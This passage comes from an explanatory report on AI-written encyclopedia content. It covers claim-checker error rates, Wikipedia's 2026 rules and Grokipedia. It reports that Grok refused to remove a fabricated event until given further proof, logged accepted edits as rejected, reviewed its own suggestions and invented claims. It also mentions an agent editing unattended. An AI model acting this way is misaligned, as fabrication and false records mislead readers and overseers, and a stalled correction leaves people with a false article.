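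| Checker | Error rates taken from | Unsupported claims caught, of 12 | Supported claims rejected, of 88 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | Wikipedia citations | 11 | 25 |
| Single model | Wikipedia citations | 10 | 10 |
| GauntletScore | Average of all 11 datasets | 9 | 16 |
| Single model | Average of all 11 datasets | 8 | 10 |

Deleting every rejected claim would leave few unsupported claims, but would also remove between 11% and 29% of the supported ones. On Wikipedia citations, the single model looks like the better choice for most purposes, since GauntletScore catches one more error but raises 15 more false alarms. The Wikipedia rates are rough because only 111 of the 358 claims were supported.

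Claims that are missing from a source are harder to catch than claims it contradicts. In *When Citations Mislead?* (2026), a test on court decisions, the model GLM-4.7 wrongly accepted 1.18% of contradicted claims but 9.55% of claims absent from the decision. This weakness matters for encyclopedia updates, where most unsupported claims are absent from the source rather than contradicted by it.

Models also err in different directions. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) tested three open models on scientific claims. Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 often answered that there was not enough evidence when there was. Mistral accepted 179 claims for which the evidence was insufficient, compared with 35 for Qwen3.

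These errors affect measurements as well as edits, since Qwen3.5-27B both wrote the text and judged its precision in Martin and Van Durme's experiments. Let p be the true share of supported claims, k the share of supported claims the judge accepts, and w the share of unsupported claims it wrongly accepts. The measured precision is then

m = kp + w(1 − p), so p = (m − w) / (k − w).

With the single model's average rates from Hobbs and Hinson (k = 0.891 for accepting supported claims and w = 0.334 for accepting unsupported ones), a measured precision of 0.878 would correspond to a true precision of about 0.98. If the judge instead accepted 98% of supported claims, with w unchanged, the true precision would be about 0.84. The number of unsupported claims per hundred could therefore be about 2 or about 16. The ranking of the three methods is more reliable than these figures, provided that the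 judge makes the same kinds of errors on all three.

A model can instead give a single verdict on the whole edit. *HelloFresh* (Franzmeyer, Shtedritski and colleagues, 2024) tested this on about 4,000 Wikipedia edits, half of which other editors had later reverted. The best model was right about 90% of the edits it approved, but it only had to recognise a fifth of the acceptable ones. Its verdicts also predict whether editors will leave an edit alone, not whether the cited source supports the edit.

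A second checker can help or do harm, depending on how good it is. In the study of scientific claims, a weaker model checked Qwen3's verdicts, and any verdict it disagreed with became "not enough evidence". This corrected 11 wrong verdicts but overturned 133 right ones. GauntletScore's two faster models were better matched. When both were confident that a source supported a claim, they were right 98.7% of the time. A system could let such claims through and have a person check the rest, which in Hobbs and Hinson's test would have been about four claims in five.

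## What have Wikipedia's editors found, and what do they now allow?

Automatic checkers leave many claims for a person to verify. Wikipedia's editors have checked such claims by hand since people began pasting chatbot text into articles. Their findings led English Wikipedia to ban most model-written text in March 2026. Most of their evidence concerns pasted chatbot text, not edits by purpose-built editor models such as WiNELL's, so it applies only partly to automated updating.

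### Articles that fail verification

The most detailed check comes from Wiki Education, which teaches students and academics to edit and brings in about 19% of English Wikipedia's new active editors. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* (2026) describes how its staff used Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, to check all 3,078 articles created through its programmes since 2022. Pangram flagged 178 (5.8%), none from before the launch of ChatGPT. About half the staff then spent a month reviewing the flagged articles.

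They expected to find invented references, but only 7% of the flagged articles had any. More than two-thirds failed verification because they cited real sources on the right subject that did not contain the information. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence failed verification.

People also cite sources that don't support their sentences. In the discussion that ColinWright (2026) started about the report on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, a commenter called crazygringo objected that this had always been a rampant problem on Wikipedia and that the staff had looked only at flagged articles. Wiki Education gives no failure rate for unflagged articles, so the objection is fair. In the comparison of gene articles with WikiCrow's, about a quarter of Wikipedia's own statements had citations that did not support them. If each of ten cited sentences had an independent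 25% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure in the article would be

1 − 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 94%.

Some failure in an article is therefore weak evidence, but failure in nearly every sentence is much stronger, because at the same human rate the chance of all ten sentences failing is less than one in a million.

The failure rate is still a poor guide to how an editor model would perform. Wiki Education's chief technology officer, Sage Ross, said at a panel summarised in the organisation's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026) that current models can state accurate facts and suggest relevant sources. He said that linking a specific claim to a specific source "is where AI usually completely breaks ...". A chatbot that writes first and looks for citations afterwards has to make that link for every sentence, whereas an editor model starts with the source. When Santillana gave models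 all the data they needed, only 10–20% of their claims lacked support.

### Real sources about something else

WikiProject AI Cleanup, a group of volunteers founded in 2023, finds the same fault in articles across the encyclopedia. In *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源*, the Taiwanese reporter 林 (2026) describes one case, the article on the beetle *Estola albosignata*. Its AI-written passages cited real German and French sources that were off topic. The French one was about a different species, but few readers of an English article would check a French source to find that out.

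The group's guide recommends first comparing a suspicious sentence with its source. If the source doesn't support it, the volunteer looks at the article's first version and the same editor's other recent additions, because other pages may have the same problem. Ellia Lebleu, who co-founded the group and edits as Chaotic Enby, said that volunteers now check citations and editing histories as well as stock phrases.

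### Errors in translations

Unsupported material can enter an article even through translation, which should be safer than writing from scratch because the original already contains the facts and citations. The Open Knowledge Association (OKA), a non-profit, pays people to translate Wikipedia articles with the help of language models. In March 2026, 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles* reported that editors had found unsupported material in OKA's translations. A draft about the La Bourdonnaye family cited a page of a book for the family's origins, but that page did not mention the family. An article on the 1879 French Senate election had gained paragraphs that cited unrelated sources. Other translations had swapped sources or added unsourced sentences.

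Lebleu found errors while checking the first few translations on a list, so these were not only cases chosen for being bad. But a few articles are too few to estimate an error rate.

In late 2025, OKA evaluated 119 articles in ten language pairs by comparing the models' drafts with the published versions. Its founder, Jonathan Zimmermann, reports the results in *Ten thousand translated articles*, writing as 7804j.

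| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| AI-generated text changed before publication | 27% |
| Corrections that fixed problems the AI had introduced | 74% |
| Corrections that fixed weaknesses in the original article | 26% |
| Errors that changed the meaning of the original | 5–6% |

These figures cover only what the translators noticed, so they don't show how many errors remained after publication. Zimmermann adds that editors have flagged well under 1% of OKA's 10,000 published articles for problems like those above, but that share depends on how many articles anyone has checked against their sources.

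The evaluation covered 1,068 hours of work, or about nine hours per article. In a job advertisement quoted by 404 Media, OKA expected translators to produce 5 to 20 articles in a week of up to 40 hours, which allows two to eight hours for each. Zimmermann told the outlet that OKA pays by the hour and sets no fixed quota. He also said that some of the problem articles came from translators with unusually high output for the time they had spent.

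In the most serious case, the translator had added material that was not in the original article and cited a page unrelated to the subject. Zimmermann concluded that the main risk comes less from translating than from translators acting as editors, when they add content, fill gaps or draw inferences. An editor model that updates an article adds content in every edit.

OKA now tells translators to leave out any sentence whose claims they haven't personally checked against a cited source. It has started using a second model to compare each translation with the original, in addition to the human review.

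### How much of the new text comes from models

Researchers at Princeton University estimated that AI had produced about 5% of some 3,000 articles created on English Wikipedia in August 2024. Later estimates for new articles and drafts are higher, at about 20% in late 2025 and 15–16% in early 2026. These figures cover only new material, and some drafts never become articles. Huang and colleagues estimated the influence of language models on Wikipedia's existing text at about 1% in certain categories.

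Such estimates depend on how accurately the detector identifies AI text. Pangram rarely seems to mistake ordinary human prose for AI text. Researchers gave it student edits made between 2015 and the launch of ChatGPT, without their dates, and it classified all of them as human. It did worse on bibliographies and outlines, which mix sentences with fragments and formatting. It also flagged some participants because the section they had copied from an existing article to work on already contained AI text added by someone else.

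Wiki Education's mid-year update, *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), acknowledges that the organisation has no good way to count the AI texts that Pangram wrongly passes as human. This makes its most encouraging result uncertain. From the second half of 2025, the organisation trained participants not to paste chatbot text and emailed those whose work Pangram flagged. Only 5% of participants triggered an alert in a live article that autumn, compared with the 25% staff had expected from the earlier trend. By mid-2026, the flagged share of student work, including drafts, had fallen to just above 10%.

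The training probably helped, but disguising AI text would also lower the flagged share. If 20% of texts were AI-written and their authors learned to disguise half of them, the flagged share would fall to 10% without anyone using AI less. Wiki Education therefore treats a flag as a reason to check the sources. A participant whose text is flagged can restore it by quoting the passage that supports each claim.

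Model-written text also reaches Wikipedia through its sources. LaLIST's *Sites d'infos générés par IA* (2026) reports that the French news site Next had identified about 20,000 French-language news sites as largely AI-generated. Wikipedia contained more than 30,000 references to 2,187 of them. A careful writer who relies on such a page can still repeat something a model made up, and an editor model that searches the web can do so much faster.

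### The rules since August 2025

English Wikipedia began with rules for deleting the worst articles and later restricted how editors write.

| Date | Rule or tool | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Speedy deletion | Articles that show clear signs of unreviewed AI output |
| 24 November 2025 | First guideline | New articles generated from scratch |
| 5 December 2025 | Edit filter | Edits that may contain AI-generated text |
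| 20 March 2026 | Current guideline | Any article content that a language model generates or rewrites |
| 16 September 2026 | Edit filter | Citations that may come from an AI system |
| 24 September 2026 | Paste warning | Text pasted from major chatbots on English Wikipedia |
| 8 October 2026 | Paste warning | The same, on all other language editions |

Deleting an article normally requires a seven-day discussion, according to heise online's *Wikipedia responds to AI flood with new rapid deletion policy*. Under the August 2025 rule, an administrator can skip the discussion in two cases: the text contains a chatbot's reply to its user, such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on", or, according to Slashdot's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles*, it cites publications that don't exist or have nothing to do with the subject. A high score from an AI detector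 is not enough, as 林 notes.

This rule catches people who didn't read what they pasted. It would miss many of the problems Wiki Education found, because most of those articles cited real sources on the right subject. It also applies only to whole articles, so it doesn't cover a bad update to one paragraph.

The November guideline, which Willison (2025) quotes, covered only new articles generated from scratch, so it did not prohibit using a model to update an existing one. The March guideline, which editors adopted by 44 votes to 2, extended the prohibition to existing articles. Quartz's *Wikipedia editors ban AI-generated articles* gave an earlier count of 40 to 2. Under Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models, using these models "to generate or rewrite article content is prohibited", with two exceptions.

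- **Copyediting.** Editors may ask a model to suggest improvements to their own writing and may use some of them after reviewing them, provided that the model adds no content of its own.
- **Translation.** Editors may use a model to translate an article from another language's Wikipedia into English, under a separate set of rules.

The first exception soon became narrower. The adopted text allowed "refinements", but by 27 March this had changed to "basic copyedits", as quoted in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026). For translations, the editor must know the other language well enough to confirm that the translation is correct. According to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*, the editor must also remove any hallucinations and check the original article's sources.

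Outside the two exceptions, model-written text is not allowed even if a person has reviewed it. WiNELL's reviewers would have accepted most of its edits unchanged, but English Wikipedia would not now permit those edits, because a model wrote the new sentences. The rule is a guideline, so editors should generally follow it, but it allows occasional exceptions. Under the guideline, writing like a chatbot is not enough evidence on its own to sanction someone.

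Later in 2026, editors adopted a faster way to clean up after repeat offenders. Wikipedia's guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content lets them undo a series of edits without reviewing each one. The person who made the edits must have a history of AI use and must also meet one of these conditions:

- other editors have blocked the person for AI use
- the person has stopped editing, or nearly so
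- the person admits using AI and agrees to the clean-up
- editors agree on a noticeboard that removal is appropriate.

The edits must also match the timing and pattern of other edits that were very likely AI-generated. If this person is the only one who has substantially written an article, it can be deleted after five days if nobody objects. Anyone may restore removed material, but they must first review all of it and its sources.

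OKA's translators are subject to a stricter rule. A translator who receives four valid warnings within six months for content that fails verification is blocked if a fifth example is found.

The paste warning is aimed at newcomers who may not know the rules. As described in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Introduce an LLM-specific version of Paste Check*, it relies on hidden data that chatbots attach to copied text. This data changes often, so the developers expected the warning to miss some cases. In early tests, it appeared for text copied from Gemini by either of two methods, but not for text copied with Claude's copy button. Pasting from the clipboard on a phone didn't trigger it. The warning would presumably not affect an automated editor model that submits its edits directly, because it never pastes anything.

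### The argument over checking

Editors mainly complain that models produce text faster than people can check it. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* quotes the explanation that reports about language models were overwhelming editors. Software agents make this worse because they can edit without a person at the keyboard. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) describes a suspected bot called TomWikiAssist that wrote several articles and edited others in early March. Lebleu, who proposed the guideline, told Adair that such an agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day".

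Checking a model's draft almost always takes longer than generating it, but the model could still save work if checking took less time than writing the text by hand. Wiki Education's staff believe they would spend far more time verifying AI-generated articles than researching and writing the articles themselves. They didn't time the two tasks, but the claim is plausible for articles in which nearly every citation fails verification, because the reviewer has to do the research again.

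An update based on one news story may be different, because the reviewer has only one page to read. Nobody appears to have measured this either. The volunteers who judged WiNELL's edits did not compare their reviewing time with the time needed to write the same updates.

Opponents of a broad ban point out that leaving articles alone also has drawbacks. Gangi Reddy and colleagues found that many edits made in 2024 cited sources that were already months or years old. Human text contains errors too, and a quarter of the corrections in OKA's evaluation fixed weaknesses that were already in the Wikipedia articles before translation. Zimmermann argues that the ban rules out careful experiments that are open about their use of AI and accountable to the community. He has an interest in the matter because OKA depends on such work, but his figures also support the editors' case. Translators changed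 27% of the AI text, and he concludes that nobody should publish it unreviewed.

Suspicion of AI use can also harm human contributors. A participant in *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?* describes a dispute over the Wikipedia article on Fern Cave, a site culturally important to the Modoc people of California. The article's author had to deny using AI four times. This is one side's account, but it shows why the guideline's warning about style matters.

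David Lovett, who writes a newsletter about Wikipedia, told Adair that the rule wasn't strict enough. Editors of smaller language editions may weigh the risks of AI differently, because there are fewer of them to write articles. In *Developing responsible approaches to AI-generated content in the Welsh language*, the National Library of Wales set a target of 1,000 new Welsh biographies written with AI under human oversight. The biographies' fact boxes and images come directly from Wikidata, a database that Wikimedia maintains, so a model doesn't have to produce them.

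### Which steps of an update remain open

Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, told the news agency AFP in June 2026 that hallucination had decreased in newer models but was still "very, very bad", as Kitson (2026) reports in *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*. He would not let AI edit articles directly, but thought it could alert editors to niche news they would otherwise miss.

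The guideline doesn't rule this out, because it restricts who writes the text but not who finds the news. Wikipedia's essay on responsibly using large language models also accepts that they have uses other than generating content. The rules apply to the five steps of an update roughly as follows.

| Step | What a model may do on English Wikipedia |
|---|---|
| Find a source | Search for news and alert an editor |
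| Extract what is new | List claims that the article lacks or contradicts |
| Decide what belongs, and where | Make suggestions for an editor to judge |
| Rewrite the paragraph | Only suggest basic copyedits to what the editor has written |
| Cite the source | Suggest a source or check whether it supports the sentence |

Some evidence suggests that people find the permitted uses helpful. Wiki Education asked students in seven classes to complete an anonymous survey each time they used AI for their Wikipedia work. In 87% of the 102 responses, students called it helpful. Their uses included finding sources and spotting missing sections or recent developments, and none reported using it to draft text. The survey did not measure whether the AI's suggestions were right.

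Knowledge Pull Requests could fit these rules fairly easily by stopping before the rewriting step. In the museum example, a model could show an editor the newspaper's report that Lena Ortiz is now the director, beside the old sentence naming Anna Reyes. The editor would then write the replacement. The editor should work from the newspaper itself, because a model can introduce errors when it extracts the claims.

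## What happened when a model rewrote an encyclopedia without human editors?

Elon Musk's company xAI launched an encyclopedia called Grokipedia on 27 October 2025. xAI's language model, Grok, writes the articles, and no human editors approve them. English Wikipedia, by contrast, allows only people to write its articles. xAI has not published its method, so outsiders have mostly studied Grokipedia by comparing its articles with Wikipedia's.

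### How Grokipedia works

Musk said on a podcast that his team had told Grok to go through Wikipedia's top million articles and "add, modify and delete". Tuquero (2025) reports in *Musk's AI-powered Grokipedia*, written for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, that Grok was supposed to search the rest of the internet, fix mistakes and add context. Some of the resulting articles are near copies of Wikipedia's and credit it as their source, but Grok rewrote others heavily.

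Grokipedia launched with 885,279 articles, about 12% of the number on English Wikipedia. Most were on popular subjects, and their Wikipedia counterparts received about 69% of English Wikipedia's page views in October 2025. By August 2026 Grokipedia had more than six million articles.

Readers can't edit an article, but they can highlight a passage and suggest a change, which Grok approves or rejects. DiResta and Robertson (2026) report in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* that the median decision took about three minutes in the first few months. Grok also suggests changes itself and then reviews them.

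### Copies and rewrites

Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, compared almost all of Grokipedia with Wikipedia. They downloaded 883,858 articles, or 99.8%, between 28 and 30 October 2025, and then

1. cut each article into overlapping passages of 250 tokens
2. used a Google model to turn each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning
3. matched each Wikipedia passage with the most similar passage in the Grokipedia article.

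For two vectors a and b, the similarity is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

which equals 1 for identical passages. The average was 0.90 for the 56% of articles marked as adapted from Wikipedia and 0.77 for the rest. Some unmarked articles were copies too. The one on the Mejia Thermal Power Station in India has the same opening as Wikipedia's, including the mistake "Commissioned on 1996".

This measure detects copying well but is poor at finding errors. If Grok changed "resigned" to "was dismissed", the two passages would still score as very similar. Triedman and Mantzarlis acknowledge that the measure can miss single words that change how a reader interprets an event.

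In a random sample of 30,000 articles, those that Wikipedia rates most highly were much more likely to be among the unmarked, more heavily rewritten ones. These were the articles on which human editors had already done the most work. Grok more often adapted short and undeveloped articles directly.

*Selective divergence between Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles* (Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026), published in May in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, found a similar split among heavily edited articles. Mohammadi and Yasseri compared 17,790 pairs from Wikipedia's 20,000 most-edited articles, combining eight measures of similarity into one score. The pairs fell into two groups, with 34% very similar and the other 66% divergent.

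| Average per article | Wikipedia, similar pairs | Grokipedia, similar pairs | Wikipedia, divergent pairs | Grokipedia, divergent pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 5,062 | 5,125 | 6,915 | 8,983 |
| References per 1,000 words | 34 | 21 | 35 | 21 |
| Reading grade | 10.2 | 10.0 | 10.9 | 16.9 |

The reading grade estimates how many years of American schooling a reader needs. Grok's rewriting raised it by six years, to about the level of a university graduate. The rewritten articles also had about one reference per 48 words, compared with one per 29 on Wikipedia, so readers have less to check them against.

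Triedman and Mantzarlis, by contrast, found that Grokipedia cites almost twice as many sources as Wikipedia overall. The two results are compatible because Grokipedia's articles are longer and Wikipedia's most-edited articles probably have more references than its average article.

### The quality of its sources

Wikipedia's editors keep a list of frequently discussed sources, with ratings of their reliability. Triedman and Mantzarlis used it to classify the citations in both encyclopedias.

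| Measure | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to "generally reliable" sources | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to "generally unreliable" sources | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Articles citing a blacklisted source | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| The same, for articles not marked as adapted | 0.9% | 11.7% |

The ninefold difference in articles citing a blacklisted source is partly due to length, because an article with twice as many citations has more chances to include one. The share of citations going to such sources also rose nearly fourfold.

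The list also favours Wikipedia, whose editors have spent years removing sources they consider bad. Triedman works part-time as a contractor for Wikimedia Enterprise, a business connected with the encyclopedia, although he did this study independently. A second set of ratings, which combines several outside assessments of news sites, gave a smaller difference in the same direction, with 27.4% of Wikipedia's citations and 21.3% of Grokipedia's going to sites in the upper part of the scale. Neither set of ratings covers most of the sites the two encyclopedias cite.

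Source quality is only indirect evidence of accuracy. An unreliable website can give someone's birthday correctly, and an article can cite a respected newspaper for a claim that doesn't appear in the cited story. Wiki Education's staff found claims missing from their cited sources in most of the AI-written articles they checked. Researchers would have to compare Grokipedia's text with the pages it cites to measure how often this happens there. Triedman and Mantzarlis left that question open.

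### Checking the claims

No study from 2026 appears to have checked a large sample of Grokipedia's claims against its own citations. Saeed and Razniewski (2026) came closest in *LLMpedia*, but they checked claims against other evidence. They took 1,000 of Wikipedia's most-edited articles that also exist on Grokipedia, and had GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, write about the same subjects from memory. Another model extracted up to ten claims from each article and compared them with both Wikipedia and up to three pages per subject, drawn from 133 selected websites.

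Grokipedia's share of supported claims was 6.9 percentage points lower than GPT-5-mini's when claims were checked against Wikipedia, and 2.9 points lower when they were checked against the selected websites. This is a poor result for an encyclopedia that cites sources throughout, since GPT-5-mini was not allowed to search for sources.

But the comparison is somewhat unfair to Grokipedia. The checking model would count a detail as unsupported if it didn't appear in the chosen evidence, even if Grok had found it on an obscure page, cited it properly, and it was true. An encyclopedia that adds material beyond Wikipedia will therefore score lower. The smaller gap on the selected websites fits this explanation.

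Ten claims are also a small sample of a 9,000-word article. The checking model was less reliable about false claims than about supported ones. In a balanced sample of 99 verdicts based on Wikipedia, it labelled 33 claims as refuted, but a human annotator counted only 24.

### Four documented errors

In its article on the Canadian singer Feist, Grok copied Wikipedia's text and added that her father died in May 2021. It cited a 2017 Vice ranking of Canadian indie rock songs. Tuquero does not call the death false, but a 2017 article can't support a claim about 2021. A simple program that compared each event's date with its source's date would have caught the mismatch.

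Human fact-checkers also make mistakes about articles rewritten by a model. PolitiFact reported that Grokipedia had the order of the Nobel Prize ceremony wrong, then withdrew the claim because Grokipedia's account was correct.

Grok also merged two men named Bill Adair, a baseball player and coach who died in 2002 and the journalist who founded PolitiFact. Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, describes reading that he had played minor league baseball for 19 years and managed the Chicago White Sox before winning a Pulitzer Prize. Claim-by-claim checking could easily miss this kind of error, because a real source about a Bill Adair supports each half of the biography. To catch it, a checker would have to confirm that all the sources are about the same person.

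Grokipedia has a separate article on the journalist, in which Adair found 32 errors. He classed only seven as hallucinations, in which Grok seemed to make up a detail, such as an award from Manhattan College. The article is 5,600 words long, which works out at

32 / 5.6 ≈ 5.7 errors per 1,000 words.

At that rate, Wikipedia's 700-word article about him would contain four errors, but he found none. This is one man's reading of one biography, though few people know the subject well enough to check it better.

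Grokipedia's article "Media bias in the United States" is an example of slanted framing. It begins by defining such bias as the "empirically observed left-liberal slant" of major news organisations, which presents one side of a dispute as the meaning of the term. Wikipedia's version isn't perfectly neutral either. Triedman and Mantzarlis consider its statement that "the floodgates opened" when untrained people could publish online perhaps too critical of the internet. They also warn that a handful of articles can't establish a pattern.

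The most widespread stale facts came from a halt in editing. In the summer of 2026, DiResta and Robertson noticed that suggestions to Grokipedia were going unanswered. They found no decisions after late April among 34,519 pages with suggested edits, and 13,002 suggestions were still waiting. They also compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after 24 April, and none had changed.

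SpaceX, for example, first sold shares to the public on 12 June. Several readers asked Grokipedia to add this, but in August its SpaceX page still described the sale as upcoming (Gil, 2026, *Is Elon Musk's Grokipedia Dead?*). Grok had usually accepted such requests before the halt, approving or implementing 76.5% of factual updates. xAI did not explain the halt, and updates resumed only in late September. A Wikipedia volunteer could have corrected the page directly, but Grokipedia's readers had to wait for the system to restart.

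Grokipedia had also left old facts beside new ones while it was working normally. Chappell (2025), reporting for the American broadcaster NPR, found that Grokipedia's article on Wikipedia first put the English edition at more than 7 million articles as of October 2025, then at "over 6.8 million" for the same month.

### Grok as its own reviewer

Grok soon became Grokipedia's main contributor as well as its reviewer. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University found that Grok's suggestions rose sharply in December 2025 and eventually made up more than three-quarters of the total. CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) reports that Grok accepted two-thirds of its own suggestions and 70% of those from people. In DiResta and Robertson's later, larger sample, automated accounts made 57.8% of edit requests.

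A rejection rate of one in three suggests that the review has some effect. Grok proposed adding a dispute between the politician Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and a television host to her article, then rejected the idea because it was a minor personal conflict, a decision many human editors would have agreed with. But Grok may miss errors in its own suggestions because the same model writes and reviews them. On 31 January 2026, Grok suggested adding to Musk's article that the files about Jeffrey Epstein had never mentioned him, although a new batch released the day before mentioned him several times.

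Removing an invented event can be harder than correcting a date. Grokipedia's article on New York Times reporter Charlie Savage said he had been criticised for selectively quoting a former FBI lawyer's plea agreement in an article of 30 July 2020. Savage (2026) explains in *Grokipedia’s Politicized Hallucinations (About Me)* that neither the article nor the criticism exists. In the real dispute, Savage had criticised a National Review writer, who conceded the main point.

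An experienced Wikipedia editor asked Grok to correct the article, citing Savage's blog post as evidence. Grok refused, partly because the request was vague and partly because Savage had published the post himself. But as Savage (2026) points out in *Fixing Grokipedia’s Fake News*, no independent source reports that a fictitious event never happened. Grok removed the claim after the editor sent a more specific request with a Justice Department press release, which showed that the plea came weeks after the supposed article.

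On Wikipedia, an editor could simply have removed the claim for lack of a source. Grok instead demanded proof that the claim was false.

The public record of these decisions is unreliable too. After a mass rewrite on 14 March 2026, the log listed many accepted suggestions as rejected because the passages they referred to had changed. Grok had approved all ten suggestions that readers made about the actress Prunella Scales in launch week. The log later listed nine of them as rejected, although their content seems to be in the article.

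### What reviewers liked, and the case against Wikipedia

Several people who found errors in Grokipedia also praised parts of it. DiResta and Robertson write that it has many well-structured and thorough articles, and that an AI-assisted encyclopedia with people involved could cover more subjects in greater depth. Savage found the basic facts in his biography accurate and more detailed than Wikipedia's. Grok also left out a story from his teenage years that he considers unimportant.

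Adair would give Grok's prose a D, since its article about him explains PolitiFact's rating scale eight times. But he thinks Wikipedia's article about him dwells on trivial events, underplays larger ones and contains no criticism of his work. He values the context and balance that Grokipedia can add, and thinks Wikipedia could use AI to find them. Triedman and Mantzarlis give an example of Grokipedia presenting information better than Wikipedia. Wikipedia lists the film roles of the Canadian actress Ellen David in one very long sentence, while Grokipedia has a readable summary and a table.

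Larry Sanger, a Wikipedia co-founder who later criticized it, thought the articles were long and sometimes repetitive but mostly substantial. However, he also notes in *Grokipedia* that the article about him gives an invented reason for his conversion to Christianity. The editor model in the museum example made the same kind of error.

Musk's main argument for Grokipedia is that Wikipedia has a left-wing bias, and he has called Wikipedia an extension of "legacy media propaganda". Mohammadi and Yasseri cite some evidence for a milder version of this complaint. Early research found a modest left-leaning slant that weakened over time, and later work found uneven coverage and differences in framing. Some people also feel that Wikipedia treats them unfairly. The New York Sun's *Grokipedia Is Misunderstood* reports that Alana Newhouse, the founder of Tablet magazine, observed that Grokipedia links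 to Tablet's articles while Wikipedia does not. The article also concedes that Grokipedia is oddly flattering about Musk.

Changing Wikipedia's sources could reduce any bias it has, but only if the change is in the right direction and of the right size. Mohammadi and Yasseri scored the news outlets that each encyclopedia cites by political leaning. In the divergent articles, Grokipedia's outlets were further to the right on average than Wikipedia's but still mostly left-leaning, and many individual articles moved left. The shift to the right was strongest in religion, history, and literature and art. The scores cover only well-known news outlets, so we can infer little from them about the wording of the articles, and Mohammadi and Yasseri did not try to determine what a balanced set of sources would be.

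A stronger argument for using models is that they could cover subjects Wikipedia lacks. When Saeed and Razniewski let models choose subjects, about 43% of them had no Wikipedia article. Grokipedia filled few of these gaps at launch because it began with subjects that Wikipedia already covered well.

### Errors of the method and aims of the operator

Some of Grokipedia's faults could appear in any encyclopedia that a model rewrites without supervision. Even under a politically neutral operator, a model could merge two people named Bill Adair or cite a 2017 article for a death in 2021. These errors serve no obvious purpose, and neither do the repetition in Adair's article or the two counts of Wikipedia's size.

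The operator has more influence over which sources a model trusts and what it looks for. Grokipedia's criteria give low priority to sources that use labels such as "pseudoscience" or present no alternative view, according to Tech Policy Press' *With Grokipedia, Top-Down Control of Knowledge Is New Again*. In an article on a fringe medical theory, this rule would count against the scientists who reject the theory, so a model that followed the rule perfectly would write a slanted article.

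The Decoder, a technology news site, found that Grok-4 could write balanced text when given simple prompts. This suggests that Grokipedia's slant comes partly from its instructions or sources, but a few prompts are too few to tell how much.

The two causes can also combine. Savage's biography was accurate, but the controversies section and other politically charged passages contained invented claims about him. He thinks Grok had instructions to include conservative criticism and made some up when it couldn't find enough. His explanation is plausible, since EDIT5 also invented more when it had to write particular sentences. Instructions to include praise or to provide balance could have the same effect. But outsiders can't test his explanation without seeing xAI's instructions.

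False sources make it even harder to assign blame. Grokipedia's original article on Renée DiResta said that her research team at Stanford had censored 22 million tweets during the 2020 election. DiResta denies this in *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities* and traces the claim to a partisan commentator. Grok may have reported its source faithfully. The mistake was relying on that source, perhaps because of xAI's preferences or because models generally have trouble recognising a plainly stated falsehood.

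### How the text spreads

Errors on Grokipedia can reach people who never visit it. In January 2026 journalists found that ChatGPT, Google's AI products, Microsoft Copilot and Perplexity were citing it, mostly in answers to obscure questions, where readers are least likely to notice a mistake. An analysis from March, which DiResta and Robertson cite, found about 356,000 citations to Grokipedia across AI systems, compared with about 25 million to Wikipedia. During the halt in updates, a chatbot that relied on Grokipedia could have repeated an outdated fact months after readers had reported it.

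Grokipedia also used Grok's own answers as sources. Triedman and Mantzarlis found 1,050 citations to conversations with Grok that users had shared on X, Musk's social network. In one, a user asked for "some dirt" on Guy Verhofstadt, a former prime minister of Belgium, and Grok described its answer as partly solid and partly speculative. Grokipedia's article on Verhofstadt repeated a claim from that answer near the start and cited the conversation.

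This is circular sourcing, in which a claim appears to have independent support, but that support traces back to the claim's original source. It can involve several steps. A chatbot might repeat a claim from Grokipedia, a news site might publish the chatbot's answer, and Grok might then cite the news site as confirmation. Each citation would pass a check against the page it names, even if nobody ever had evidence for the claim.

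Wikipedia's editors have deprecated Grokipedia, meaning they generally don't accept it as a source. Their reasons include circular sourcing, poor verifiability and copyright. A Wikipedia editor who cited Grokipedia would often be citing an altered copy of Wikipedia, and the references would seldom show this. At launch, only about 1 in 100,000 of Grokipedia's citations pointed to Wikipedia or its sister sites. For instance, Grokipedia gives the same opening date for the Mejia power station as Wikipedia and repeats its grammatical mistake, so someone checking the date could mistake the copy for independent confirmation.
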